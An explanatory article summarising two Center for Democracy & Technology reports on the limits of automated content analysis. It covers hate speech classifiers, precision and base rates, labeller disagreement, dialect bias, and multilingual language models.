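# Two Center for Democracy &amp; Technology reports on the limits of automated content analysis

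## CDT and how software classifies text

Automated content analysis is the use of software to infer information, themes or categories from text, such as whether a post is hate speech or an email is spam. Social media companies use it to find posts that break their rules, and some policymakers have proposed using it to screen travellers and suspects. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group in Washington, has published two reports on how far policymakers should trust such software. The 2017 report covers social media posts, and the 2023 report covers languages other than English.

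CDT is a nonpartisan nonprofit that works on civil rights and civil liberties in technology policy. The Packard Foundation, one of its funders, says it was founded in 1994, though CDT's own 2023 report gives 1996. Language software interests a civil liberties group because its errors can harm people. If a program mistakes a joke for a threat, it can remove lawful speech, and the same mistake can count against a visa applicant. In *Lost in Translation*, Nicholas and Bhatia (2023) tie these errors to two rights: free expression, when a company wrongly takes down a post, and freedom from discrimination, when a system misreads a job or visa application.

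Natasha Duarte, Emma Llansó and Anna Loup published *Mixed Messages?* in November 2017. They wrote it for policymakers, and it ends with questions for officials to ask about any content analysis tool. Duarte, Llansó and Loup (2018) wrote a conference version for researchers who might explain the technology to those officials. Gabriel Nicholas and Aliya Bhatia published *Lost in Translation* in May 2023, with recommendations for companies, researchers, research funders and governments. It mainly covers models trained on many languages at once, most of which have far less digitised text than English. Both reports review existing research and contain no new experiments.

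Companies have a strong reason to automate moderation despite the risk of error. People post hundreds of millions of items a day, more than any workforce of human moderators could review, as Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) pointed out in *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021). So the practical question is usually how often the software goes wrong and in which direction, and answering it takes some knowledge of how people build and test these programs.

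### Building a classifier

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to a category. Someone has to define that category before anyone writes the code, which is fairly easy for spam but not for hate speech. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found no universally accepted definition of hate speech in the research it reviewed for *Evaluation in Online Safety* (2024). Platform rules also often depend on what a poster intended, and a 2025 review, *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*, found that detection models typically do little to capture intent. A classifier can therefore perform well at its assigned task even when that task differs from the rule the platform means to enforce.

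People then label examples by hand. To build a spam filter, according to Nicholas and Bhatia, a developer gathers many emails, marks each as spam or not spam, trains the program on some and keeps the rest for testing. The examples used for training are part of the training data, the text a system learns from.

Training is easiest to understand through a very small example. In *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, a chapter of a standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) train a classifier on five film review snippets. Three are negative ("just plain boring", "entirely predictable and lacks energy", "no surprises and very few laughs") and two are positive ("very powerful", "the most fun film of the summer"). The classifier then has to label a new snippet, "predictable with no fun".

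The method, naive Bayes, ignores word order and relies on counts. It gives each category a score:

score = (share of training examples in the category) × (the estimated frequency, in that category, of each word in the new text, all multiplied together)

The estimated frequency of a word is its count in the category plus one, divided by the number of words in the category plus the number of different words in the whole training set. Adding one stops a word that never occurred in a category from reducing the entire product to zero. The negative reviews contain 14 words, the positive ones 9, and the vocabulary comes to 20. "Predictable" and "no" each occur once in the negative reviews and never in the positive ones, so their frequencies are 2/34 for negative and 1/29 for positive. "Fun" goes the other way, with 1/34 and 2/29. The program skips "with", which appears nowhere in the training examples.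 The scores are:

- negative: 3/5 × 2/34 × 2/34 × 1/34 ≈ 0.000061
- positive: 2/5 × 1/29 × 1/29 × 2/29 ≈ 0.000033

The negative label has the higher score, which is correct. Dividing that score by the sum of the two gives a probability of about 65%. But the program counted "fun" as evidence of praise, although the reviewer wrote "no fun". It got the right answer because two other words outweighed that one. Practical classifiers learn from thousands of examples, and many use better methods, but they too learn whatever went with the labels in the training data.

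The developer then tests the classifier by running it on the examples held back earlier and comparing its output with the human labels. The examples have to be new to the program, since one that had memorised its training data would otherwise get a perfect score.

The last decision is the threshold, the probability above which the system flags a text. A filter for negative reviews would flag "predictable with no fun" at a threshold of 50% but not at 90%. A higher threshold generally means fewer false alarms and more misses. Ofcom describes a study of more than 400 million Facebook comments that relied on such thresholds, because Facebook automatically hid or removed comments whose scores passed them. Choosing the threshold is a policy judgement rather than a mathematical one, because it depends on how bad a wrongful removal is compared with a missed threat.

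### Keyword filters and language models

In an older approach, which needs no training, someone writes a rule and the program applies it. In lecture slides for a University of Edinburgh course, Ross (2025) gives the example of a filter that marks any message containing "Viagra", "Sildenafil" or "Cialis" as spam. Such rules are easy to understand, but they are expensive to set up and maintain, and they miss any spam that doesn't contain the listed words.

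Keyword filters also catch things they should not. This matters little for drug names in email but a great deal for slurs, because people also use slurs when they quote rap lyrics or talk among friends. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, observed that keyword methods tend to catch ordinary offensive language because they treat every message with a listed term as hate speech. Stanford HAI reports that when people labelled tweets containing words from a hate speech lexicon in one exercise, only 5% of the tweets were judged hate speech by a majority of labellers, so a filter that removed all of them would have been wrong about 95% of the tweets by that standard.

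A classifier trained on labelled examples can do better, because it weighs each word against the others. But it learns only from those examples, so it gets no information from a phrase that does not occur in them.

Language models, which are trained to predict missing or next words, reduce this problem. In Nicholas and Bhatia's example, a model given "I was a bad student, I used to skip ____" should assign a high probability to "class", a low one to "rope" and almost none to "clamoring". The text already contains the answer, so nobody has to label it, and developers can train on enormous amounts of it. Google trained BERT, a widely used model from 2018, on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. Two years later OpenAI trained GPT-3 on roughly half a trillion.

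The model uses all this text to build a kind of map, on which words and sentences that occur in similar contexts lie close together, such as "It's so cold outside!" and "I better wear a jacket". Since 2017 most of these models have used a design called the transformer, which relates each word to the others in a passage. Nicholas and Bhatia illustrate the improvement with a system meant to detect suicidal thoughts. An earlier model might have confused "I just wish I was dead" with "omg I'm dead", where the words around "dead" change its meaning.

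A developer can turn a language model into a classifier by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for one task. A spam filter built on BERT may need only a handful of labelled emails to recognise spam that is worded differently from them, because BERT already represents similar phrases in similar ways. Training a model the size of GPT-3 from scratch cost millions of dollars, so most developers adapt a model someone else has built. A flaw in a popular model can therefore appear in many products.

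With the larger models, a developer can also skip fine-tuning and prompt the model with a definition of hate speech and a post, asking whether the post fits the definition. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, or few-shot if the prompt includes a few examples. Bethencourt, Connors and Schirch (2025), in *Tending to the Digital Commons*, report significant advances in hate speech detection with large language models. Prompting removes most of the work of collecting training labels, but developers still need to define the category and check the results against posts that people have labelled. Gaps in the model's original training text can also matter. Nicholas and Bhatia note that a model trained only on formal writing may never learn that "brick" is New York slang for cold.

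### Accuracy, precision and recall

A classifier built to detect threats is right when it flags a threat or passes over a harmless post, and wrong when it flags a harmless post or misses a threat. The usual measures of its performance are different ratios of the counts of these four outcomes.

Accuracy is the share of all texts for which the classifier's label matches the human reference label. *Text Classification* (Minneker, 2026) describes it as overall correctness. Precision is the share of flagged texts that belong to the category, and recall is the share of texts in the category that the classifier flags. For example, if a hate speech classifier has 80% precision and 60% recall, four out of five posts it flags are hateful, and it flags 60 of every 100 hateful posts.

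Classifiers with similar precision can differ widely in recall, so comparing them on precision alone can mislead. Ofcom tested Perspective API, Google's general-purpose tool for scoring toxic comments, and HateXplain, an academic model, on the same labelled set of social media comments. Their precision in detecting hate speech was almost identical, at 79% for Perspective and 78% for HateXplain, but HateXplain found 78% of the hate speech and Perspective only 13%. The comparison favoured HateXplain because its makers had trained it on very similar data, and Ofcom says that Perspective might do far better on other data.

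Companies also publish figures that are none of these measures. Facebook said that its systems took down 27 million pieces of hate speech in the last three months of 2020, and that in 97% of cases they acted before any user had flagged the post. The 97% figure compares the speed of the software with that of users, among posts that Facebook removed. It is not an accuracy rate, because it does not measure how much hate speech stayed up or how many removals were mistakes.

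Even a properly measured accuracy rate can mislead when the category is rare, as threats and terrorist propaganda are. For example, a hypothetical tool flags 80% of real threats and wrongly flags 20% of harmless posts. Its developers test it on 2,000 posts, half of them threats. A government agency then runs it on 100,000 posts, of which 100 are threats.

| | Balanced test set | Live posts |
|---|---|---|
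| Real threats | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harmless posts | 1,000 | 99,900 |
| Threats flagged | 800 | 80 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 200 | 19,980 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 80% | about 0.4% |

The tool, its recall and its accuracy are the same in both columns, but the base rate, the share of posts that are threats, is different. The tool flags 20,060 of the live posts, and 80 of those are threats. The agency's staff would have to read about 250 flagged posts to find each one, and the tool would miss another 20 threats. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate on the same posts.

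In general, if *p* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When *p* is tiny, the share of flags that are correct depends almost entirely on *f*. For half of its flags on the live posts to be correct, the tool could wrongly flag only 80 of the 99,900 harmless posts, or about 0.08%. Its original rate of 20% is about 250 times as high.

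The tool might still help someone decide what to read first, because a flagged post is about four times as likely to be a threat as a post picked at random. But more than 99% of its flags are wrong, which makes them far too unreliable to justify removing a post or refusing a visa. A buyer who had seen only the test results could not know this.

### When the labellers disagree

All of these measures treat the human labels as the truth. Ofcom concedes that there may be no objective truth about what counts as hate speech, but assumes that human labels are at least more accurate than a classifier's. How safe this assumption is depends on intercoder reliability, the extent to which different people agree when they label the same texts.

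Two people labeling posts will sometimes agree by chance. If each marked a random 5% of posts as hateful without reading any, they would still agree on about 90% of posts, nearly all of them posts that neither had marked. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, a score that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, instead of just counting how often people agree. The score would be 0 for these two people, and it is 1 for perfect agreement. On the scale that Ofcom cites, 0.21 to 0.40 counts as only "fair".

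Low agreement among labellers makes a classifier's measured accuracy less informative. When three people label a post and split two to one, the usual practice is to record the majority's label as correct and drop the third. A classifier that always matches the majority then scores 100%, even if a third of the labellers think it is wrong on every contested post.

A Stanford team tried to measure how much disagreement among labellers affects models' scores. They first estimated how consistently each labeller judged the same kind of language, to filter out mistakes and inconsistency, and then scored existing models against the disagreements that remained. They used ROC AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.0. On toxic speech, models that had scored 0.95 by the conventional method scored at most 0.73. Part of the shortfall would remain for any classifier, however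 capable, that has to give one answer to people who disagree.

Mitchell Gordon, a member of the team, doubts that giving labellers more precise instructions would solve the problem, because they end up suppressing their real views to give the "right" answer. Labellers would then agree more often, and measured accuracy might well rise too, but the platform's users would still disagree as much as before.

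## The 2017 report on social media text classifiers

When Duarte, Llansó and Loup wrote *Mixed Messages?*, governments were pressing platforms to remove more posts, more quickly. Four large companies had agreed to a European Union code of conduct on illegal hate speech in 2016, and a 2017 German law set heavy penalties for large platforms that missed short deadlines for removing illegal content. David Kaye, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, warned in an April 2018 report to the Human Rights Council that such rules could lead companies to remove lawful posts to avoid liability. The European Commission was also urging platforms to use algorithms to find illegal content. Stanford CIS (2017), an internet law centre, objected that an algorithm cannot distinguish Syrian war footage posted by ISIS from the same footage posted by human rights advocates.

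In mid-2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) told contractors that it hoped to use similar software to automate "extreme vetting", the Trump administration's name for tougher checks on visa applicants. The software was to search social media and other sources and estimate, among other things, whether an applicant would become a "positively contributing member of society". ICE renamed the project later that year. In May 2018, the Washington Post reported that the agency had given up on predictive software and would pay for human analysts instead.

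The Department of Homeland Security's 2016 pilot programs had given little reason for confidence. Patel, Levinson-Waldman and colleagues (2019) described them in *Social Media Monitoring*, a report from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York. In three of the four programs used on refugees, the applicants' accounts showed no clear link to a security concern, even for people whom other checks had identified as possible threats. Staff often could not tell whether an account belonged to the applicant.

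### The five limits

Duarte and colleagues thought such proposals rested on the false assumption that software can read large amounts of text with the nuance people bring to small amounts. They gave five reasons to doubt it.

**Training domain.** Classifiers work best on the kind of text they were trained on and may be unreliable on anything else. The word "sick", for example, means something different on a medical forum than among music fans. *All You Need Is “Love”* (2018) tested seven published hate speech models and found that they performed well only on the type of data they were trained on, and that model design mattered less than the data and the labelling criteria. A good result on tweets is therefore weak evidence that a tool will work on visa applicants' Facebook posts.

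Duarte and colleagues warned that the tools can amplify prejudice already present in language, and that they are likely to be less accurate for groups that seldom appear in the training data. Instagram's comment filter is an example of the first problem. According to Kaye's *Promotion and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression* (2018), the filter treated "Mexican" as a slur because the word so often appeared near "illegal" in its training data.

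The best-known example of poor accuracy for an under-represented group is a language-identification tool that misidentified African American English as Danish. Su Lin Blodgett and Brendan O'Connor reported it in 2017. To study dialect, they needed many tweets in African American English, but Twitter does not record its users' race. Blodgett and other colleagues had already matched the locations of tweets to census data on the surrounding neighbourhoods and trained a model to learn which words were associated with each population. This gave them a collection of 59.2 million tweets, each with an estimate of how closely its language resembled that of each population.

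Blodgett and O'Connor then compared how language-identification tools handled tweets in black-aligned and white-aligned language. According to the summary in Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber's *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), widely used tools were more likely to misclassify African American English as not English. One tool labelled "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!!" as Danish with 99.9% confidence. That tweet is only an anecdote, but it shows that a program's confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy. The error also matters because language identification often comes first in a chain of programs, so a post discarded as Danish never reaches an English classifier.

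A classifier needs a clear, consistent definition of the speech it is supposed to find, and policy debates rarely produce one. "Positively contributing member of society" is an extreme case, but hate speech is also hard to define. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained the same simple type of classifier on five sets of labelled tweets, then ran all five classifiers on the same large collections of tweets. The classifier trained on the 2017 dataset by Davidson and colleagues marked 1.9% of white-aligned tweets as hate speech, while one trained on another team's 2018 dataset marked 6.1%. The method was the same, so the threefold difference must come from how each team chose and labelled its tweets and defined its categories.

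When a category is this vague, developers tend to substitute something they can measure. Patel and colleagues worried that software built to find "threats" would rely on substitutes that reflect stereotypes. They pointed to border officers who question Muslim travellers about their religious practice, such as whether they attend a particular mosque.

Duarte and colleagues argued that the error rates in published research, and the disagreements among the people who label the data, are reasons not to use the tools widely for consequential decisions. The classifier that Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained on the 2017 dataset performed unevenly. It had 96% precision and 88% recall for merely offensive language, but 32% precision and 53% recall for hate speech, which means that about two-thirds of the tweets it classified as hate speech had a different label in the data. The three researchers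 acknowledged that a better model would have performed better, since they had deliberately chosen a simple one.

Agreement between people was also limited. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) asked people whether tweets were offensive to them personally. Pairs of labellers gave the same answer 74% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.30, only "fair" on the scale that Ofcom uses. Kappa was 0.48 when the question was whether a tweet could offend anyone.

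People who know about a filter can evade it by changing their wording. New America's *The Limitations of Automated Tools in Content Moderation*, which cites Duarte and colleagues on this point, gives the example of white supremacists who used company names such as "Google" and "Yahoo" in place of ethnic slurs. Banning those words would also remove a great deal of ordinary conversation.

All the models tested in *All You Need Is "Love"* were also vulnerable to cruder tricks: typos, altered spaces between words and added harmless words. The naive Bayes film review classifier, for example, gave "predictable with no fun" a 65% probability of being negative, but two changes that would not fool a human reader lower that figure. If the reviewer misspells "predictable", the program skips the word because the misspelling isn't in the training data, and the probability drops to 52%. Adding "summer"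 to the correctly spelled phrase, to make "predictable summer with no fun", lowers it to 44% and changes the label to positive, because "summer" occurred once in the training data, in a favourable review.

### Recommendations

Duarte and colleagues held that people must still review flagged content for platforms to avoid over-censorship, and they cautioned against relying on classifiers to decide who gets to speak or who may enter the country. They did not ask anyone to stop using the tools. Their questions for policymakers were meant to help officials judge a particular tool before adopting it.

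Human review is sensible advice, but it can only correct the software's mistakes on harmless posts it flagged, because reviewers never see the threats it missed. It also depends on reviewers being willing to overrule the software. Kaye noted a tendency to defer to automated decisions, and reported that large platforms described human review as increasingly infeasible at their scale.

### How others used the report

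In his April 2018 report to the United Nations Human Rights Council, Kaye cited the CDT report twice in a paragraph on automated moderation. He accepted that software can match known images of child sexual abuse, but thought that "extremist" content usually requires a judgement about context. He cited CDT for the view that language software faces the same difficulty. His second report of 2018, on artificial intelligence, makes a similar case without citing CDT.

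In *General monitoring of communications in order to block “undesirable” Internet content*, Korff (2018), a professor of international law, quoted CDT's warning while opposing a European plan for copyright filters. He went further than CDT, which had called for safeguards and human review, and concluded that filters are "inherently inappropriate" for deciding whether something is hate speech or support for extremism. He also dismissed as "snake oil" a British government tool that supposedly detected 94% of ISIS propaganda with a 99.99% success rate.

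Those numbers are less absurd than Korff thought, but they leave out the base rate, the share of uploads that are propaganda, on which the tool's usefulness depends. If 99.99% means that the tool wrongly flags one harmless item in 10,000, about 90% of its flags will be correct when one upload in 1,000 is propaganda, but fewer than 1% will be correct when one in a million is.

New America, a Washington think tank, relied on the report most heavily. Eight of the 18 notes in its chapter on the limits of automated moderation cite the report, on subjects from accuracy to dialect. CDT's *Do You See What I See?* (Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó, 2021) extended the analysis to images, video and audio, and again set out five limits.

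The most striking number associated with the report comes from the Brennan Center. Patel and colleagues wrote that the best language tools reach about 80% accuracy and that top-rated ones generally manage 70–75%. From this they inferred that such tools would misinterpret 20–30% of posts. Their endnote cites Duarte and colleagues, together with three other studies:

- one reported 80% accuracy in telling hate speech from general profanity;
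- one averaged 76% in classifying hate speech on Twitter;
- one reported 71.2% for software that rewrites slang and abbreviations as standard English.

The last of these is not a classification task, so it is weak evidence of how often a tool would misread a threat. According to the endnote, accuracy is "somewhat slippery" because it measures agreement with human labels, which may be wrong.

Even if the 70–80% figure is right, the inference from it fails because it assumes that a tool will have the same overall error rate on live posts as on a test set. That is unlikely when the mix of posts is different. Suppose a hypothetical tool catches 60% of threats and wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts. On a test set that is half threats, its accuracy is 77.5%, which is within the Brennan Center's range. On 100,000 live posts containing 100 threats, its accuracy is about 95%, so it misclassifies about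 5% of posts rather than 22.5%.

The tool flags 5,055 of those posts, but only 60 of them are threats, so nearly 99% of its flags are wrong. The Brennan Center's figure would overstate how many posts this tool misreads and greatly understate how often it is wrong about the people it flags, who are the ones with something to lose. The State Department planned to collect social media details from about 15 million visa applicants a year. If the tool read one harmless post from each of them, it would wrongly flag about 750,000.

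### The 2019 studies of racial bias

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber soon found much stronger evidence for CDT's warning about bias. They used the collection of dialect-labelled tweets to test their five classifiers. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from users who mostly wrote in black-aligned language, did the same for white-aligned language, and compared how often each classifier applied its negative labels. In nine of eleven comparisons, black-aligned tweets received the label significantly more often. The largest gap came from the classifier trained on the 2017 dataset, which labelled 17.3% of black-aligned tweets as offensive, compared with 6.5% of white-aligned ones.

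A higher rate of flags does not prove a higher rate of errors, since the two groups might use offensive words at different rates. They did differ in this way, with one reclaimed slur appearing in about 2.25% of the black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones. The researchers therefore compared only tweets that contained the same keyword. In most cases the gap shrank, but it did not go away.

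Sap and colleagues came closer to measuring errors directly by counting wrong flags on tweets that people had already labelled. Their classifier, also trained on the 2017 dataset, marked 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English.

Judged by accuracy alone, the same classifier did better on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). It could be that accurate while getting 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English wrong because such tweets were rare in the test data. Since the classifier made errors on only 5.7% of all tweets in the dialect, inoffensive tweets can have made up at most about one in eight. A program that calls nearly everything offensive will be accurate on data like that, but it will treat many ordinary speakers of the dialect unfairly. This is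 probably the best argument for asking a vendor for error rates by group rather than one overall figure.

Some of the bias came from the labels. Sap and colleagues took 1,351 tweets and collected five judgements of each under three sets of instructions. In 42.5% of cases, labellers with no extra information said that a tweet in African American English could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the tweet's dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked labellers to consider the author's likely race. So human review may not correct the software's bias if reviewers see only the text, as the people who labelled the training data did.

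Neither study shows how the large platforms' own systems behaved, because the researchers trained their classifiers on public data. But Sap and colleagues also tested Google's Perspective, a tool that websites used. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and an equivalent phrase in African American English a score of 95%.

### Language models and visa screening

Large language models have eased some of the five limits. Training domain is less of a problem because a developer can now describe a category in a prompt instead of labelling thousands of posts from every new platform. Typos and stray words should also cause fewer errors in a model that processes a whole passage than in one that counts words. People can still invent new code words, however.

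Better software has not settled what counts as hate speech. In 2025 Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes of the University of Pennsylvania ran more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups of people through seven systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Perspective. Different systems gave the same sentence markedly different scores, and the differences were especially large for some groups. A platform that switches supplier may therefore in effect change its rules without meaning to. These models are now several generations old, and newer ones may agree more, but agreement would not show that their definition was right.

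Language models still showed dialect bias in 2024. In a study in *Nature* that year, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models text in African American English or standard American English and asked for judgements about the writer. The models were more likely to suggest less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English and to suggest convicting them of crimes. Training on human preferences had made the models' answers to direct questions about African Americans more positive, but it had not removed the prejudice about dialect. The study did not test hate speech detection, but it suggests that a developer who checks a model only by asking it about race could miss dialect bias.

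The difficulty with intent is harder to remove, because the post often doesn't contain the necessary information. Even people can misread intent. Patel and colleagues recount that in 2012, border agents in Los Angeles refused entry to a British man who had tweeted that he was going to "destroy America", by which he meant party. A current language model may well know the slang, but it would still have to guess whether a stranger was joking.

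The US government has nevertheless returned to automated screening. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department was starting a program called "Catch and Revoke", which would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. Officials wanted to cancel the visas of people who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. Three labour unions sued in October 2025, alleging that the government was using automated tools to monitor and punish lawful opinions.

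This task is harder than the one ICE abandoned in 2018 might suggest, even with much better software. "Appears to support" is a loose category, close to ordinary political speech about a war. If a tool wrongly flagged 5% of 50,000 harmless accounts, it would put 2,500 students under suspicion. Homeland Security's immigration service was more cautious at the time of the 2016 pilots. Patel and colleagues report that its rules prohibited staff from denying a benefit solely because of public-source information such as social media posts, which the service considered inherently unreliable.

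## The 2023 report on multilingual language models

Critics had accused social media companies of doing too little about incitement to violence in Ethiopia, Nigeria and Myanmar. By 2023, several companies were using a single language model to moderate posts in many languages, which is cheaper than maintaining a separate model for each one. Meta said that its model XLM-R could detect harmful content in all 100 languages in its training data. Google's Perspective covered 18 languages, and the dating app Bumble screened messages for abuse in at least 15.

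Nicholas and Bhatia wrote *Lost in Translation* because companies were already using multilingual language models, but policymakers had barely discussed them. They doubted that one model could work well in 100 languages, mainly because so little training text is available for most languages.

### The resourcedness gap

Resourcedness is the volume, quality and variety of the text available in a language for training models. English accounts for about 64% of websites, though only 16% of the world's people speak it. Nicholas and Bhatia divide languages into five tiers, according to the datasets available in 2020:

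| Tier | Examples | Number of languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely high | English | 1 | 1.1 billion |
| High | Arabic, French, Japanese, German, Spanish, Mandarin | 6 | 2.7 billion |
| Medium | Hindi, Portuguese, Bengali, Indonesian, Hebrew | Dozens | 2.7 billion |
| Low | Swahili, Amharic, Haitian Creole, Zulu, Burmese | Hundreds | 0.5 billion |
| Extremely low | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Bora | Thousands | 1.1 billion |

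The report adapts its tiers from Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), who counted the labelled datasets in two large catalogues and used Wikipedia pages as a measure of unlabelled text in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They placed 2,191 languages, or 88% of the total, in the bottom class, which has almost no data of either kind. The report's speaker totals are only a rough guide. It gives 0.5 billion speakers for low-resource languages, but what appear to be the corresponding classes in the original study total about 1.3 billion.

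Even a language with many speakers can have few resources. Fula, for example, has tens of millions of speakers in West Africa but very few datasets for researchers to use. The text that does exist is often of poor quality. Much of what developers collect from the web is machine-translated or labeled as the wrong language, and the cleaner text tends to come from a few unusual sources, such as Wikipedia and the Bible. For a while, entering the word "dog" two dozen times in Google Translate and translating it from Maori to English produced a passage about the return of Jesus.

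Multilingual models inherit this imbalance. Google trained mBERT, the multilingual version of BERT, on 104 languages, with 15.5 GB of text in English and as little as 10 MB in Yoruba, a ratio of 1,550 to 1. *Are All Languages Created Equal in Multilingual BERT?* (Wu and Dredze, 2020) reports these figures, based on the size of each language's Wikipedia archive. The ratio somewhat overstates the imbalance in training because Google oversampled the languages with less text, but repeating the same 10 MB does not teach a model new words.

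BLOOM, a model from the BigScience research project, was an attempt to represent more languages properly. But its training data was 30% English and only 1.2% Indonesian, a language with hundreds of millions of speakers. *BLOOM* (2022) gives matching figures of 485 GB of English and 20 GB of Indonesian in a total of 1.61 TB.

### Cross-lingual transfer and machine translation

Developers train one model on many languages in the hope of cross-lingual transfer, in which the model applies patterns from a language with plenty of text to one with little. Nicholas and Bhatia give the example of a climate researcher who wants to collect Hindi tweets about the weather, including one that means "I put a shawl on in August". If a model is trained only on Hindi, its training text may never have "thaand" (cold) close to "shaal" (shawl), so it could miss the connection. A multilingual model's training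 text may have "thaand" near "cold", "cold" near "shawl", and "shawl" near "shaal". The model represents the words in each pair as related, so it also relates "thaand" to "shaal".

Transfer between languages is real, but in Wu and Dredze's experiments it made up for only part of the missing text. They trained separate BERT models for Latvian, Afrikaans, Mongolian and Yoruba, and these did worse than mBERT. Adding a related language to the training data helped, but not enough to match mBERT. However, mBERT itself did badly on the 30% of its languages with the least text. At picking out names of people, places and organisations, it scored more than 10 percentage points below an older method on the smallest languages.

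It is uncertain why multilingual models can apply what they learn in one language to another. Some researchers think the models learn rules common to all languages, while others think they are just good imitators. According to Nicholas and Bhatia, the evidence at the time suggested that the shared rules were fairly narrow, such as matching singular and plural verbs to their subjects, and would be little help in deciding whether a post is a threat.

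Developers can also fill gaps with machine translation. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways to do this. A developer who wants to detect terrorist content in Basque but has few Basque examples could use "translate-train", which means translating English training data into Basque and fine-tuning a multilingual model on the result. With "translate-test", the developer instead uses an English classifier and translates each Basque post into English before classifying it. Translation errors distort what the model learns in translate-train and the posts it classifies in translate-test.

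Translation can still be the better choice. Lin, Mihaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Generative Language Models*, tested both approaches on choosing the right ending for a short story. Their multilingual model averaged 65.4% across 11 languages. An English-centred model given English translations of the stories averaged 72.6%, and scored 12 points higher than the multilingual model in Burmese. The researchers cautioned that such tests may overstate the benefit of translation, because the non-English versions had been translated from English.

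### The four limits

Nicholas and Bhatia identify four weaknesses of multilingual models. Some of their examples are documented findings, and others are hypothetical.

The report begins with errors and unnatural phrasing in translated text. In English a dove suggests peace, but the Basque word for dove, "uso", can be an insult to a man's masculinity. A model that had learned "uso" only from translated English might miss the insult in a call for violence. This is plausible, but the report cites no system that has made this mistake. The evidence is stronger that translated text is widespread and differs from what native speakers write. Even official Catalan government websites have used Google Translate, so developers may train on translations without choosing to.

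Multilingual models can also miss local context, a problem that extends CDT's 2017 warning about unfamiliar kinds of text. In most places "Bangladeshi Muslim" is a neutral description. In the north-east Indian state of Assam, according to a 2019 report by the campaign group Avaaz, it can be coded hate speech because it casts Assamese Muslims as foreigners. A model could pick up the neutral meaning from other languages, such as Bengali, and apply it to Assamese, though this example is hypothetical.

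Researchers have observed a similar problem in translation software. Hungarian pronouns do not indicate gender, and around 2020 Google Translate was adding "he" or "she" when translating Hungarian sentences into English. This supports the general worry that assumptions from one language can carry over into another, but it does not show how often a hate speech classifier would make errors as a result.

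The evidence is strongest for unequal performance. Nicholas and Bhatia write that multilingual models "do not and cannot" work equally well in all languages, partly because of the "curse of multilinguality", in which performance declines as developers add languages to a model of fixed size. Each new language may help related ones through transfer, but all of them share the model's limited capacity.

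Conneau and colleagues, who coined the term "curse of multilinguality", measured the effect with a test in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Training a model on 15 languages instead of 7 improved the results, especially for languages with little text. With more than 15, accuracy fell in all languages, and the average dropped from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100.

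"Do not" is well supported, but "cannot" is too strong. When Conneau and colleagues enlarged their 30-language model, it caught up with their 7-language model, although a larger 100-language model still lagged. Two years later, *Larger-Scale Transformers for Multilingual Masked Language Modeling* (2021) reported that a multilingual model with 10.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, had beaten a much smaller English-only model on English tests. In *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) proved that a model's map of language needs only about 30 extra dimensions to accommodate 7,000 languages. The proof shows that a good map exists, but not that training on scarce, poor-quality text will produce it. The practical obstacles are therefore data and money, and a company can choose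 which languages to spend money on. Nicholas and Bhatia fear that companies will neglect languages whose speakers are poorer or have less political power.

A vocabulary skewed towards English adds to the inequality. A language model has a fixed list of words and word fragments, which developers usually fill with the most frequent ones in the training text. A multilingual model might therefore include the rare English word "riposte" but not "escritorio", the ordinary Spanish word for a desk, and it might lack some letters used in Tigrinya. It would have to assemble the missing words from smaller fragments, which makes their meaning harder to learn.

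These examples are illustrations, but vocabulary size measurably affects accuracy. When Conneau and colleagues expanded a 100-language model's vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 entries without changing the total number of parameters, its average accuracy rose by 2.8%. Vocabulary is probably not the main problem in every case, though. Wu and Dredze judged that mBERT's vocabulary covered the four low-resource languages they studied reasonably well.

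Failures are also hard to find and trace. Google researchers found that a Perspective model flagged Italian tweets containing "sfiga", which means bad luck, as hate speech. Only three training examples contained that string of letters, and two were labeled hate speech because "sfigati" is an insult meaning "losers".

That error was real, but Nicholas and Bhatia then imagine a multilingual model carrying it over to "şanssız", the Turkish word for unlucky. An engineer looking at the Turkish mistake would have little reason to search the Italian training data. The Italian case is partly reassuring because the researchers found the cause. But they were looking in the right language and had access to the training data, which outsiders seldom have.

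Finding errors requires tests written by people who know the language and its politics. To label inflammatory posts in Bosnia and Herzegovina, a company would need people who understand several languages and ethnic conflicts but do not take sides. Repeating that for every conflict and language would be enormously expensive.

### The study of hate speech detection

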